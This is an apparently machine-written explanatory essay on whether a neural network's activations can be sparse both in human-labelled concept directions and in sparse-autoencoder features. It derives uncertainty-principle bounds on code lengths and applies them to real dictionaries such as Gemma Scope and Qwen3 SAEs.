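# Can a neural network's activations be sparse both in human concepts and in the network's own features?

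## What are the two vocabularies, and what would it mean to be sparse in both?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units, or neurons. This list is the layer's activation vector for that input. Call it x and its length d. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer with d = 512 in a small language model. In large models, d is in the thousands.

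Interpretability research tries to work out what such a list means, often by rewriting it. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space, and adding up other arrows can produce the same arrow. A direction is an arrow of length one. A dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms, and the code of x in that dictionary is a list of weights, which are the amounts of each atom to add to produce x. With one atom for "cat" and one for "happy", the code (2, 0.5) means two parts cat and half a part happy. The number of nonzero weights in a code is its L0, and a code with few of them is sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses "dictionary size" for the number of atoms and "description length" for the largest number of atoms that any input needs.

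All of this can help interpret a network only if the network combines meanings by something like addition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an image network by adding the activation vector for a picture of an elephant to the one for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such cases, the match beat a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten cases is a small sample, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites models in which some concepts do not take this linear form. Still, addition is a good approximation for many concepts, and everything below depends on it.

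### Directions that people have labelled

To make a dictionary of human concepts, someone picks a concept and collects examples of it. *FastCAV* (2025) describes the standard method for image models, in which the user supplies images that show the concept and random images, then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell their activation vectors apart. The probe compares a weighted sum of the vector's d numbers with a threshold, which defines a flat boundary through the space. The concept's direction is perpendicular to that boundary. *Probing the Probes* (2025) keeps only the direction of the weights, because their size grows without limit when an unconstrained probe is trained on perfectly separable examples.

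Another method takes less computation and needs no classifier. It averages the activation vectors of the examples that have the concept and subtracts the average for the examples that lack it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds directions for "valid" and "plausible" arguments this way. It sorts the examples by the model's predicted labels, whether or not they are correct, because it studies how the model represents the two concepts.

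Researchers can also build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a list of labelled concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions. The units of its concept layer already have human labels, so nobody has to search for the concepts afterwards.

### Directions that the network itself seems to use

A network's native features are the variables it computes with, and people may not have names for them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

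Neurons are the obvious candidates for native features, and using them takes no extra computation, because the code of x in the dictionary of single neurons is x itself. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular ones. If each input involves only a few features, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference. A dictionary for such a network must be overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the space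 has dimensions.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a single neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss in predicting the next word is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even when features are not crowded.

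Either way, researchers look for better atoms than neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns x into values for a large set of units called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's direction, then adds the results and a constant offset to give a rebuilt vector x̂. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on latent activity. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this kind on the smallest of their three Qwen3 language models, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160, so fewer than one latent in a hundred is active at a time.

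In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE learns its concepts during training, whereas the designers of a CBM specify them beforehand. Someone then has to work out what each SAE latent responds to. The latents are estimates of the network's native features, and it remains open whether a network has one true set of them.

### One vector, two codes

Place the human concept directions side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and the native feature directions as the columns of a matrix F. Leave out constant offsets. If both dictionaries can express x exactly, then

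x = Hα = Fβ

where α is the code in human terms and β the code in native terms. The question is whether α and β can both have few nonzero entries. (An overcomplete dictionary offers infinitely many exact codes for the same vector, so what counts is the shortest.) People can read a short description in human terms. A short description in native terms is more likely to follow the computation that the network carries out.

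The difficulty already appears in two dimensions. Suppose the human directions point east and north, and the native directions point northeast and southeast, 45 degrees away. A vector of length 1 pointing east has the human code (1, 0), but its native code is (0.71, 0.71), because it combines equal parts of northeast and southeast. A vector pointing northeast needs one nonzero weight in the native code and two in the human code. A vector that lies along none of these axes needs two in each. So every vector except zero needs at least three nonzero weights across the two codes. Uncertainty principles extend this kind of count to many dimensions.

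How much the second native weight matters depends on the angle between the native pair and the human pair. At 5 degrees, the eastward vector still has two nonzero native weights, but their sizes are 0.996 and 0.087, and dropping the smaller one loses less than 1% of the vector's squared length. At 45 degrees, dropping either one loses half. L0 is 2 in both cases, which is a reason to measure how accurate a short approximation is as well as how long the exact code is.

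One can also cheat by adding concepts to the native dictionary. If "east" becomes a third atom, the eastward vector has a code of length one in both vocabularies. Overcomplete dictionaries can do this on a large scale. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the extreme case is an SAE with one latent for every data point, which represents each input with a single latent without explaining anything.

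### Building a vector and reading it out

In the equation above, a code specifies how to build x from atoms, while a probe takes x as given and returns a number. A vector built from few atoms can still activate many probes.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two roles. Each feature has a representation vector, which the network adds in when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which measures the feature. They illustrate the difference with "cat" and "happy". To add numbers to their example, suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy. An input with two parts cat and no happiness has the activation vector (2, 0). If we measure happiness by multiplying this vector, entry by entry, with happy's representation vector and adding the results, we get a false reading of 1.2, even though the activation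 vector contains only cat's representation vector. The probe vector (0, 1.25) correctly gives 0 because it is perpendicular to cat's representation vector, and it gives exactly 1 for one part happy.

When there are more features than dimensions, not every feature can have such a perfect probe, so some interference remains. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at a time, the number of neurons required grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoding method is allowed, but nearly with the square of k when the decoder must be linear, as a probe is. They also show that a feature's probe vector can be almost perpendicular to its representation vector, but only if at least one of the two is long. When both have length close to 1, they must nearly coincide.

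In trained models, the direction a probe reads is far from the direction along which the classes differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on two language models. Each probe took an activation vector from the model's written-out reasoning and predicted whether copying it into a run that answers at once would produce the right answer. A standard correction turns a probe's weights into an "activation pattern", which estimates the direction along which the classes differ. Measured by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, this pattern nearly matched the difference of class means (median 0.99). The median cosine between the pattern and the probe weights was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts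 of Influence* (2025) explains that an activation vector contains the signal plus unrelated distractors, and a good probe tilts away from the signal to cancel the distractors.

A dictionary H meant for building vectors should therefore hold differences of means or activation patterns, not raw probe weights. But if the happy texts in the sample mention cats more often than the other texts do, the difference of means for "happy" will also contain some of the "cat" direction.

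### Dense descriptions and incomplete ones

A human description of x can fail because it is too long or because no description exists. A long description means the code is dense, but a patient reader can still get through it. No description exists when the dictionary is incomplete. For example, 50 concept directions in a layer of 512 neurons span at most 50 of the 512 dimensions, so no weighted sum of them, even one that uses all 50, can produce a vector that has a component outside those dimensions. Describing that vector requires new concepts, which is a problem because probing finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for.

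Completeness alone is easy to achieve, because any 512 directions, even random ones, are complete as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Nearly every vector then has an exact code in which nearly every weight is nonzero.

Native dictionaries also have gaps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied a public set of SAEs to the language model Gemma-2-2B and found that the share of variation in the activations they failed to reconstruct ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one. For real networks, then, x = Fβ holds only up to an error term, which can be as large as the part the latents explain. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a linear function of x predicts much of this error, so it isn't just noise. When half the variation is missing, an L0 of 80 doesn't mean that 80 latents describe the whole activation.

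### Three senses of "faithful"

People call an explanation faithful when it accurately describes the network, but they test this in at least three ways, which can give conflicting results.

One test of an explanation is whether we can reconstruct the activation vector from it. The usual score is variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the error's variance to the activations' variance.

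Another test is whether it predicts the output. The researcher replaces x with the rebuilt x̂, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse its predictions become. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses a common version called loss recovered, which is 1 if the swap does not worsen the predictions and 0 if it worsens them as much as setting the activations to zero would. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions, so small errors in rebuilding can matter to the output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a severe case, in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

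The most demanding test is to intervene on x, changing the amount of a concept and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Probes often lack this kind of evidence. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

Mehrafarin and Konstas show that success at reading a model's activations does not guarantee success at intervening on them. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, one probe per task could tell useful reasoning states from useless ones fairly well, scoring 0.84 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But turning the model's activation vector toward one averaged direction per task left its accuracy at 46%, the same as without intervention. Directions built separately for each question raised it to 85%. The comparison is not quite fair to the averaged direction,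 because a full turn also erases most of what the vector held about the particular question.

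## What does the uncertainty principle prove about two vocabularies?

The two-dimensional count of nonzero weights extends to d dimensions through a theorem from signal processing, where the two vocabularies are time and frequency. No sound has a very short description in both. A click lasts an instant but contains every frequency, and a pure tone has one frequency but lasts the whole recording.

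### From time and frequency to any pair of bases

Heisenberg's 1927 uncertainty principle, about a particle's position and momentum, measures spread by variance. Variance requires an order and a distance, which a list of concepts lacks. For example, "striped wing" is no closer to "beak" than to "tail". In *Uncertainty Principles and Signal Recovery* (1989), Donoho and Stark counted nonzero entries instead. The Fourier transform rewrites a recording of n samples as a weighted sum of n standard waves. Unless the recording is pure silence, the number of nonzero samples times the number of waves with nonzero weight is at least n.

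Their proof depended on an algebraic property of the Fourier matrix, so it doesn't apply to activation vectors, which have neither samples in time nor frequencies. Donoho and Huo (2001) proved a bound for any two orthonormal bases. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, gave an elementary proof of a bound up to twice as strong. Wigderson and Wigderson (2020), in *The uncertainty principle*, made it clearer still how little these results depend on the Fourier transform. They derived a family of them from two of its properties, that none of its entries is large and that it preserves length.

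An orthonormal basis is a set of d mutually perpendicular directions of length one, and it gives every vector exactly one code. The weight on an atom is the dot product of the vector with that atom (multiply entry by entry and add), and by Pythagoras the squared weights add up to the squared length of the vector. We assume for now that the human concept directions and the native features each form such a basis, although real dictionaries rarely do and overcomplete ones cannot, because they have more than d atoms.

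### Measuring how dissimilar the bases are

The cross-coherence μ of two bases is the largest absolute cosine between any atom of one and any atom of the other:

μ = max |hᵢ · fⱼ|, over all human directions hᵢ and all native directions fⱼ.

The value of μ cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when an atom of one basis is the same as an atom of the other, or its opposite. It also has a minimum, which Elad and Bruckstein derive by counting. The cosines form a table with d rows and d columns. Row i holds the weights of hᵢ in the native basis, so its squares add up to 1, and the squares in the whole table add up to d. The table has d² entries, so the average square is 1/d. The largest square, μ², is at least the average, so μ is at least 1/√d.

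For d = 4096 the minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016, the cosine of an angle of 89.1 degrees. When μ is at its minimum, all the cosines in the table have the same size. Every human direction is then almost perpendicular to every native one, and no native feature matches it better than any other. The standard basis and the Fourier basis reach this minimum (Ricaud and Torrésani, 2013, *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications*).

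### The proof

Write the same nonzero vector in both bases, x = Hα = Fβ. Its squared length is its dot product with itself, and nothing prevents us from using the human code for one copy of x and the native code for the other:

‖x‖² = (Hα)ᵀ(Fβ) = αᵀHᵀFβ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ (hᵢ · fⱼ) βⱼ

Each cosine in the double sum has size at most μ. Replace them all by μ, and all the weights by their absolute values, and the sum can only grow:

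‖x‖² ≤ μ ‖α‖₁ ‖β‖₁

Here ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The remaining task is to turn these sums into counts. Among all codes with ‖α‖₀ nonzero weights and a given total of squares, the sum of absolute values is largest when the nonzero weights have equal size (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Since the squares add up to ‖x‖², this gives

‖α‖₁ ≤ √‖α‖₀ ‖x‖ and ‖β‖₁ ≤ √‖β‖₀ ‖x‖

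Put these into the previous line, divide by ‖x‖², and square:

**‖α‖₀ ‖β‖₀ ≥ 1/μ²**

The sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product, so it also follows that

**‖α‖₀ + ‖β‖₀ ≥ 2/μ**

For the two-dimensional axes 45 degrees apart, μ is 0.71 and 2/μ is 2.83. L0 is a whole number, so the total is at least 3, as found before. Donoho and Huo's earlier bound on the sum was 1 + 1/μ, which is 65 when μ = 1/64. Elad and Bruckstein's bound of 2/μ raises that to 128.

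Wigderson and Wigderson use a different argument that better explains why the bound involves a product. A native weight βⱼ is the dot product of x with fⱼ, so each human weight contributes at most μ times its size to βⱼ. If μ is small, βⱼ can be large only when many human atoms contribute. The largest native weight is therefore at most μ‖α‖₀ times the largest human weight. By the same reasoning, the largest human weight is at most μ‖β‖₀ times the largest native weight. Multiplying the two inequalities and canceling the weights gives the product bound again.

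The middle line of the first proof is also useful because training methods often penalize the sum of absolute weights rather than the number of nonzero weights. For a vector of length one, it shows that ‖α‖₁‖β‖₁ is at least 1/μ, so the two sums total at least 2/√μ. Chatterjee's lecture slides, *Uniqueness and Uncertainty* (2014), include this bound on the total. When μ = 1/64, the bound is 16, compared with the minimum of 2 that holds for any vector of length one.

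Both arguments involve only the atoms with nonzero weight, so one can replace μ with the largest cosine among those atoms, which may be much smaller. μ is the maximum over the whole table, so if one human direction out of thousands coincides with a native feature, then μ = 1 and the general bound is trivial, even for inputs unrelated to that concept.

### Which vectors meet the bound?

Four dimensions are enough to see the theorem at work. Let the human basis be the standard one, so that the human code of a vector is just its four entries. Let the native basis be the Hadamard basis:

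½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Every cosine between the two bases is ½ or −½. So μ = ½, the smallest possible value for d = 4, and both the product and the sum of the two counts must be at least 4.

The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two Hadamard atoms, so its native code is (1, 1, 0, 0). It has two nonzero weights in each vocabulary and meets both bounds exactly. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero human weight and four nonzero native weights, since its native code is (½, ½, ½, ½). The product of these counts is 4, which meets the product bound exactly, but their sum is 5, which is above the minimum.

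Ties like these require equality at every step of the proof, so the nonzero weights within each code must have equal size, every pair of atoms in use must have a cosine of size μ, and the signs must all agree. Doubling the first entry of (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (2, 0, 1, 0), whose nonzero weights are unequal. Its native code is (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has four nonzero weights instead of two.

For the Fourier transform, the vectors that meet the product bound with equality are spike trains (equal spikes at equal intervals) and any vectors made by shifting them in time or frequency or rescaling them. *The Donoho–Stark Uncertainty Principle for a Finite Abelian Group* (Matusiak, Özaydin and Przebinda, 2004) extends this description to a wider class of transforms, including the Hadamard transform.

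At d = 4096 and μ = 1/64, the two counts must have a product of at least 4096 and a sum of at least 128. A vector that uses only one human concept therefore needs all 4096 native features, but a vector can also use 64 of each, which is less than 2% of each vocabulary. Most researchers would call that sparse in both, since 64 is below both L0 targets that He and colleagues set for their sparse autoencoders. So even when the two vocabularies are as dissimilar as geometry permits, the theorem allows a vector to be sparse in both, though not very sparse in both.

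The formula shows how quickly the constraint weakens as the vocabularies become more alike. Each entry below is the smallest number of native features that the product bound permits.

| Human concepts in use | μ = 1/64 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4096 | 100 | 12 |
| 5 | 820 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 205 | 5 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 2 | 1 |

Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart, which few people would call a match. Yet at that value the theorem barely constrains a description that uses five concepts.

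These figures are lower bounds, and a particular pair of bases can be much more restrictive than its μ suggests. The clearest case is the Fourier transform of a list whose length is a prime number p. Tao's *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order* proves that the two counts then add up to at least p + 1. Changing d from 4096 to the prime 4093 hardly changes μ, and the general theorem gives a minimum total of 128 in both cases. But a list of 4093 numbers with 64 nonzero entries has at least 4030 nonzero Fourier weights, while a list of 4096 numbers with 64 nonzero entries can have as few as 64. The difference arises because 64 equally spaced spikes fit evenly into 4096 positions, but no number of spikes between 1 and 4093 fits evenly into 4093 positions.

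Which atoms a description uses also matters. A train of 64 equally spaced spikes among 4096 positions needs only 64 waves, whose frequencies are also equally spaced. If the 64 frequencies are neighbours instead, a vector built from those waves can have at most 1/64 of its squared length on the 64 spikes. This follows from a result of Donoho and Stark's, which Riegler and Bölcskei (2018) reprove in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*. The coherence argument gives no limit here, since 64 times 64 already reaches 4096. Such cases are more typical than spike trains. In *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, Candès and Romberg (2004) proved that for almost all choices of a set of positions and a set of frequencies, even much larger sets, no signal is confined to both.

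### One human concept in native terms

An interpretability researcher often starts with a single concept, such as "past tense", and wants to know how many native features it involves. In this case, x is a human direction h, so the human code has one nonzero weight, and only the cosines between h and the native features matter. We write c for the largest absolute value of these cosines.

In an orthonormal native basis those cosines are the weights of h, and their squares add up to 1. If n of them are nonzero, each square is at most c², so 1 ≤ nc², and therefore

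n ≥ 1/c²

The same reasoning applies to approximate descriptions. Any n features together account for at most nc² of the squared length, so keeping 90% of it requires at least 0.9/c² features.

| Best cosine c | Share of squared length in the best feature | Fewest features, exact | Fewest features, keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 | 90 |
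| 1/64 | 0.02% | 4096 | 3687 |

If the feature that best matches a concept has a cosine of 0.3 with it, a researcher knows without searching further that no handful of features can rebuild the concept's direction. But a high cosine does not guarantee that a few features are enough. With a cosine of 0.9, the remaining 19% of the squared length may lie in one other feature or be spread across thousands with tiny weights.

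Detecting a concept can take far fewer features than rebuilding its direction. In the Hadamard example, suppose inputs contain only two possible vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 1, 0, 0) when it is absent. Rebuilding the first vector takes all four native features, the Hadamard atoms, but the weight on the second atom is enough to detect the concept, since it is ½ when the concept is present and −½ when it is absent.

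### Descriptions that leave something out

The exact codes of real activation vectors are nearly always dense, so the theorem holds for them but is uninformative. If both codes have 4096 nonzero entries, the product 4096 × 4096 is far above any bound. In practice, people use short codes that keep most of the vector, so the useful question is how short two such codes of the same vector can be.

Suppose that p human atoms give a version of x whose error has length at most ε‖x‖, and that q native atoms give one whose error has length at most ε′‖x‖. Donoho and Stark proved an approximate bound for time and frequency, and Riegler and Bölcskei prove it for any two orthonormal bases:

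pq ≥ (1 − ε − ε′)²/μ², provided that ε + ε′ is at most 1.

The errors in this formula are lengths, whereas variance explained is based on squared lengths. A code that keeps 90% of the squared length therefore has an error of √0.1, or about 0.316. With two such codes, the minimum product is multiplied by (1 − 0.316 − 0.316)², or about 0.135. At d = 4096 and μ = 1/64, it falls from 4096 to about 553, so losing a tenth of the squared length on each side seems to remove almost seven eighths of the constraint.

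Most of that drop comes from the method of proof. Riegler and Bölcskei start from x, discard the minor human atoms, and then project the rest onto the native atoms that the short native code uses. They bound the total error by adding the lengths of the two errors. This bound allows the final vector to be as short as 0.368, but it could be that short only if both errors pointed directly opposite to x. They don't, because the part that a code discards is perpendicular to the part it keeps. By Pythagoras, the kept part therefore has length √0.9, or about 0.949, rather than 0.684.

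An argument based on angles avoids this waste. It goes back to Landau and Pollak's work on time and frequency. Let u be the direction of the kept human part and v the direction of the kept native part.

The cosine between x and u is 0.949, so the angle between them is 18.4 degrees. The angle between x and v is the same. The angle between u and v is therefore at most 36.9 degrees, and their cosine is at least 0.8. But u uses only p human atoms and v only q native ones, so the steps of the main proof, applied to u · v instead of x · x, show that this cosine is at most μ√(pq). Hence μ√(pq) ≥ 0.8, and

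pq ≥ 0.64/μ²

which is about 2621 at μ = 1/64. If the two codes are equally long, each needs at least 51 or 52 atoms, compared with 64 for exact codes. The looser formula would have allowed 24.

When both codes keep the same share a of the squared length, the angle argument gives pq ≥ (2a − 1)²/μ² for any a of at least one half. The minimum products at μ = 1/64 are:

| Share kept by each code | Donoho and Stark's form | Angle argument |
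|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4096 | 4096 |
| 99% | 2621 | 3934 |
| 90% | 553 | 2621 |
| 75% | none | 1024 |
| 50% | none | none |

The last row reflects a real possibility, not a weakness of the proof. Suppose a human direction and a native direction have a cosine of 1/64, and we add them and scale the result to length one. Each direction alone then accounts for 50.8% of the vector's squared length. The vector therefore has an approximate description with L0 = 1 in each vocabulary, even though the L0 values of exact descriptions in this space must multiply to at least 4096. Allowing descriptions to miss about half of the vector thus removes the limit on how short they can be in both vocabularies at once. Real dictionaries sometimes miss this much, as the sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B did at one late layer.

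The angle argument also limits how much of x a fixed number of concepts can keep. If 80 native features rebuild x exactly, p human concepts can keep at most 80pμ² of its squared length. For ten concepts at μ = 1/64, that is 800/4096, or less than 20%. This form of the theorem is the most useful for interpretability because it limits how much variance a short list of concepts can explain. It still needs a μ close to the minimum, since at μ = 0.1 the limit for ten concepts is above 100% and excludes nothing.

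Another way to handle small weights is to replace L0 with a count that largely ignores them. Divide each squared weight by the total, treat the results as probabilities, and compute their entropy S. Then eˢ is an effective count of atoms. It equals m when m atoms have equal weights, and it is never larger than L0. Ricaud and Torrésani describe an inequality, found independently by two groups of researchers, under which the product of the two codes' effective counts is at least 1/μ². Because an effective count cannot exceed L0, this is stronger than the original theorem. In the earlier example of native axes turned by 5 degrees, the eastward vector has an L0 of 2 but an effective count of 1.05, which much better reflects how nearly one feature describes it.

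All the approximate versions rely more heavily than the exact theorem does on the conversion between codes preserving length. Wigderson and Wigderson prove the exact product bound even for conversion matrices that stretch some directions more than others, as long as the matrices satisfy a weaker condition with some strength k, which replaces 1/μ² in the bound. To prove the approximate bound in squared length, however, they needed the matrices to preserve length up to a constant factor. Ayoush (2026), in *On approximate support versions of Donoho–Stark uncertainty principles for k-Hadamard operators*, showed that no proof could avoid this requirement by constructing matrices for which k grows without limit while a single entry on each side holds nearly all the squared length. With a million entries and suitable settings in his construction, the product of the two exact counts must be at least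 8, yet one entry of the input and one entry of the output each hold 99.6% of the squared length on their side.

### When a short human description guarantees a short native one

Everything so far sets lower limits. Small cosines rule out short descriptions, but large cosines do not guarantee them. A guarantee comes from the translation matrix T, the table of weights that writes each human concept direction as a sum of native feature directions. In symbols H = FT, and therefore

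x = Hα = F(Tα)

so Tα is a native code for x. If every human direction is a sum of at most s native ones, and x uses k human concepts, then this code has at most ks nonzero weights. Five concepts with ten features each need at most 50 features. They need fewer if the concepts have features in common, or if some weights cancel.

The proof is one line long and doesn't use angles, so it doesn't need orthonormal bases. It also works for overcomplete dictionaries, where Tα is one of many native codes and the shortest is no longer than Tα.

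This guarantee cannot conflict with the uncertainty principle. If h uses s features of an orthonormal native basis, the squares of their weights add up to 1, so at least one weight has size 1/√s or more. A sparse translation matrix therefore means μ is at least 1/√s, and the minimum product 1/μ² is at most s. When μ = 1/64 and d = 4096, every human direction has 4096 native weights of equal size, so the translation matrix has no zeros. Whether a short explanation in human concepts must be long in native features thus depends on how many native features each concept needs, which is a fact about the network that cannot be derived from a theorem.

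The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Even if every human concept uses few native features, hundreds of concepts may use the same native feature. When both bases are orthonormal, that feature's weight on each concept is the cosine between the two, which is also the concept's weight on the feature. Describing the feature in human terms would then take hundreds of concepts.

The ks rule needs more care when translations are approximate, because the errors can add up. Suppose each concept's short list of native features keeps 90% of its squared length. If the discarded parts are perpendicular to one another, a combination of perpendicular concepts also loses 10%. In the worst case, the discarded parts all point the same way, and a combination of k equally weighted perpendicular concepts loses k times 10%.

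A translation table that omits small entries can lose all of a vector built from ten concepts. Suppose ten perpendicular human directions each have 10% of their squared length on the same native feature, and the table omits that feature every time because it seems minor. The directions can be arranged so that adding them in equal amounts cancels their other parts and leaves only the omitted feature. The resulting vector has a native code with a single nonzero weight, but the shortened table rebuilds none of it.

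## Do the bounds apply to real networks and their dictionaries?

The product bound assumes two orthonormal bases, which real dictionaries rarely are. A more general theorem covers other dictionaries, but its bound is weaker.

### One extra factor for each dictionary

Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, proved a product bound for any two dictionaries, whether overcomplete or incomplete. It needs one new quantity, the within-dictionary coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms of the same dictionary. Call it μ_H for the human dictionary and μ_F for the native one, and keep μ for the cross-coherence. If a nonzero vector has an exact code with p human atoms and another with q native atoms, then

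**pq ≥ [1 − μ_H(p − 1)] [1 − μ_F(q − 1)] / μ²**

where a bracket counts as zero if it is negative. For orthonormal bases both brackets equal 1, and the old bound returns. This is the form that Riegler and Bölcskei give. The original version by Kuppinger and colleagues divides by the square of the largest cosine anywhere in the two dictionaries combined, so two near-duplicate SAE latents weaken it twice, once in the bracket and once in the denominator.

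The brackets come from the first step of the proof. Take the dot product of x with one active human atom hᵢ. In an orthonormal basis this gives exactly αᵢ. In a general dictionary the other active atoms contribute as well, each by at most μ_H times its weight, so the result has size at least |αᵢ| − μ_H(‖α‖₁ − |αᵢ|). Computed from the native code, the same dot product has size at most μ‖β‖₁. Hence

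|αᵢ| − μ_H(‖α‖₁ − |αᵢ|) ≤ μ‖β‖₁

Adding this up over the p active human atoms gives

[1 − μ_H(p − 1)] ‖α‖₁ ≤ pμ‖β‖₁

The same steps with the dictionaries exchanged give [1 − μ_F(q − 1)] ‖β‖₁ ≤ qμ‖α‖₁. Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling ‖α‖₁‖β‖₁ gives the theorem.

A bracket has to be able to reach zero because overlapping atoms can cancel. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise cosines of −½. Adding them in equal amounts gives the zero vector, which needs no human concepts to represent it. The bracket for these atoms is 1 − ½(q − 1), which reaches zero at q = 3.

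### Where the bound runs out

Random directions are a convenient test case because their cosines are easy to predict. In 4096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size, but the largest among many pairs is several times that. With 1,000 random concept directions and 65,536 random features, the largest cosine is about 0.09 among the 65.5 million concept-feature pairs, about 0.098 among the more than two billion feature pairs, and about 0.075 among the concept pairs.

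The native bracket is then 1 − 0.098(q − 1), which reaches zero by q = 12 active features. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that any vector has more than 12 active features, whatever the human dictionary.

| Active concepts | Fewest features if each dictionary had perpendicular atoms | Fewest features under the general theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 4 |
| 15 | 9 | no limit |

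Rearranging the features can reduce their coherence only down to a limit called the Welch bound. As Tropp quotes it in *The Sparsity Gap*, N atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). The argument again adds up squares. The table of all dot products between the N atoms has N ones on its diagonal, and because the atoms lie in d dimensions, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least N²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least N²/d − N for the other N(N − 1) entries, so their average square is at least the quantity under the root.

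For 65,536 features in 4096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.015. Even a dictionary that attained this bound would have a native bracket of zero at 68 active features. When the dictionary is very large, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the bracket reaches zero at about √d + 1 active features. A layer would need more than 22,000 dimensions for the bracket to stay positive at an L0 of 150.

Most real SAEs are past this point. One of the largest public collections is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 language models, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. For four layers of each model, the collection also includes SAEs with target L0s of 50 and 150 and, at one site per layer, SAEs with up to a million latents. The Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues,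 with target L0s of 80 and 160, are in the same range.

With random features in 4096 dimensions, the theorem would rule anything out only for the SAEs with an L0 of 10, and even then very little. Ten features could not exactly match a single concept, but the theorem does not rule out their matching a combination of two. Widening the dictionary weakens the bound further. A million random directions have a largest cosine of about 0.11, so the bracket reaches zero at ten or eleven features. For such a dictionary, the theorem rules out nothing at an L0 of 50, 100 or 150.

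The theorem also requires exact codes, which SAEs do not provide. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one SAE with 16,384 latents from the first Gemma Scope suite, lists a variance explained of 0.75 and a cosine of 0.92 between the activation vector and its reconstruction. Inserting the reconstruction into the model raises its prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, compared with 12.44 when the activations are ablated. But a cosine of 0.92 is an angle of 23 degrees, so a theorem about the reconstruction applies to a noticeably different vector. Riegler and Bölcskei prove a version that ignores small weights in an exact code. If those weights make up a tenth of the total absolute weight, the native bracket for the random features reaches zero at 11 features instead of 12. Their version does not cover a part of x that the dictionary misses.

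### Active atoms matter more than the maximum

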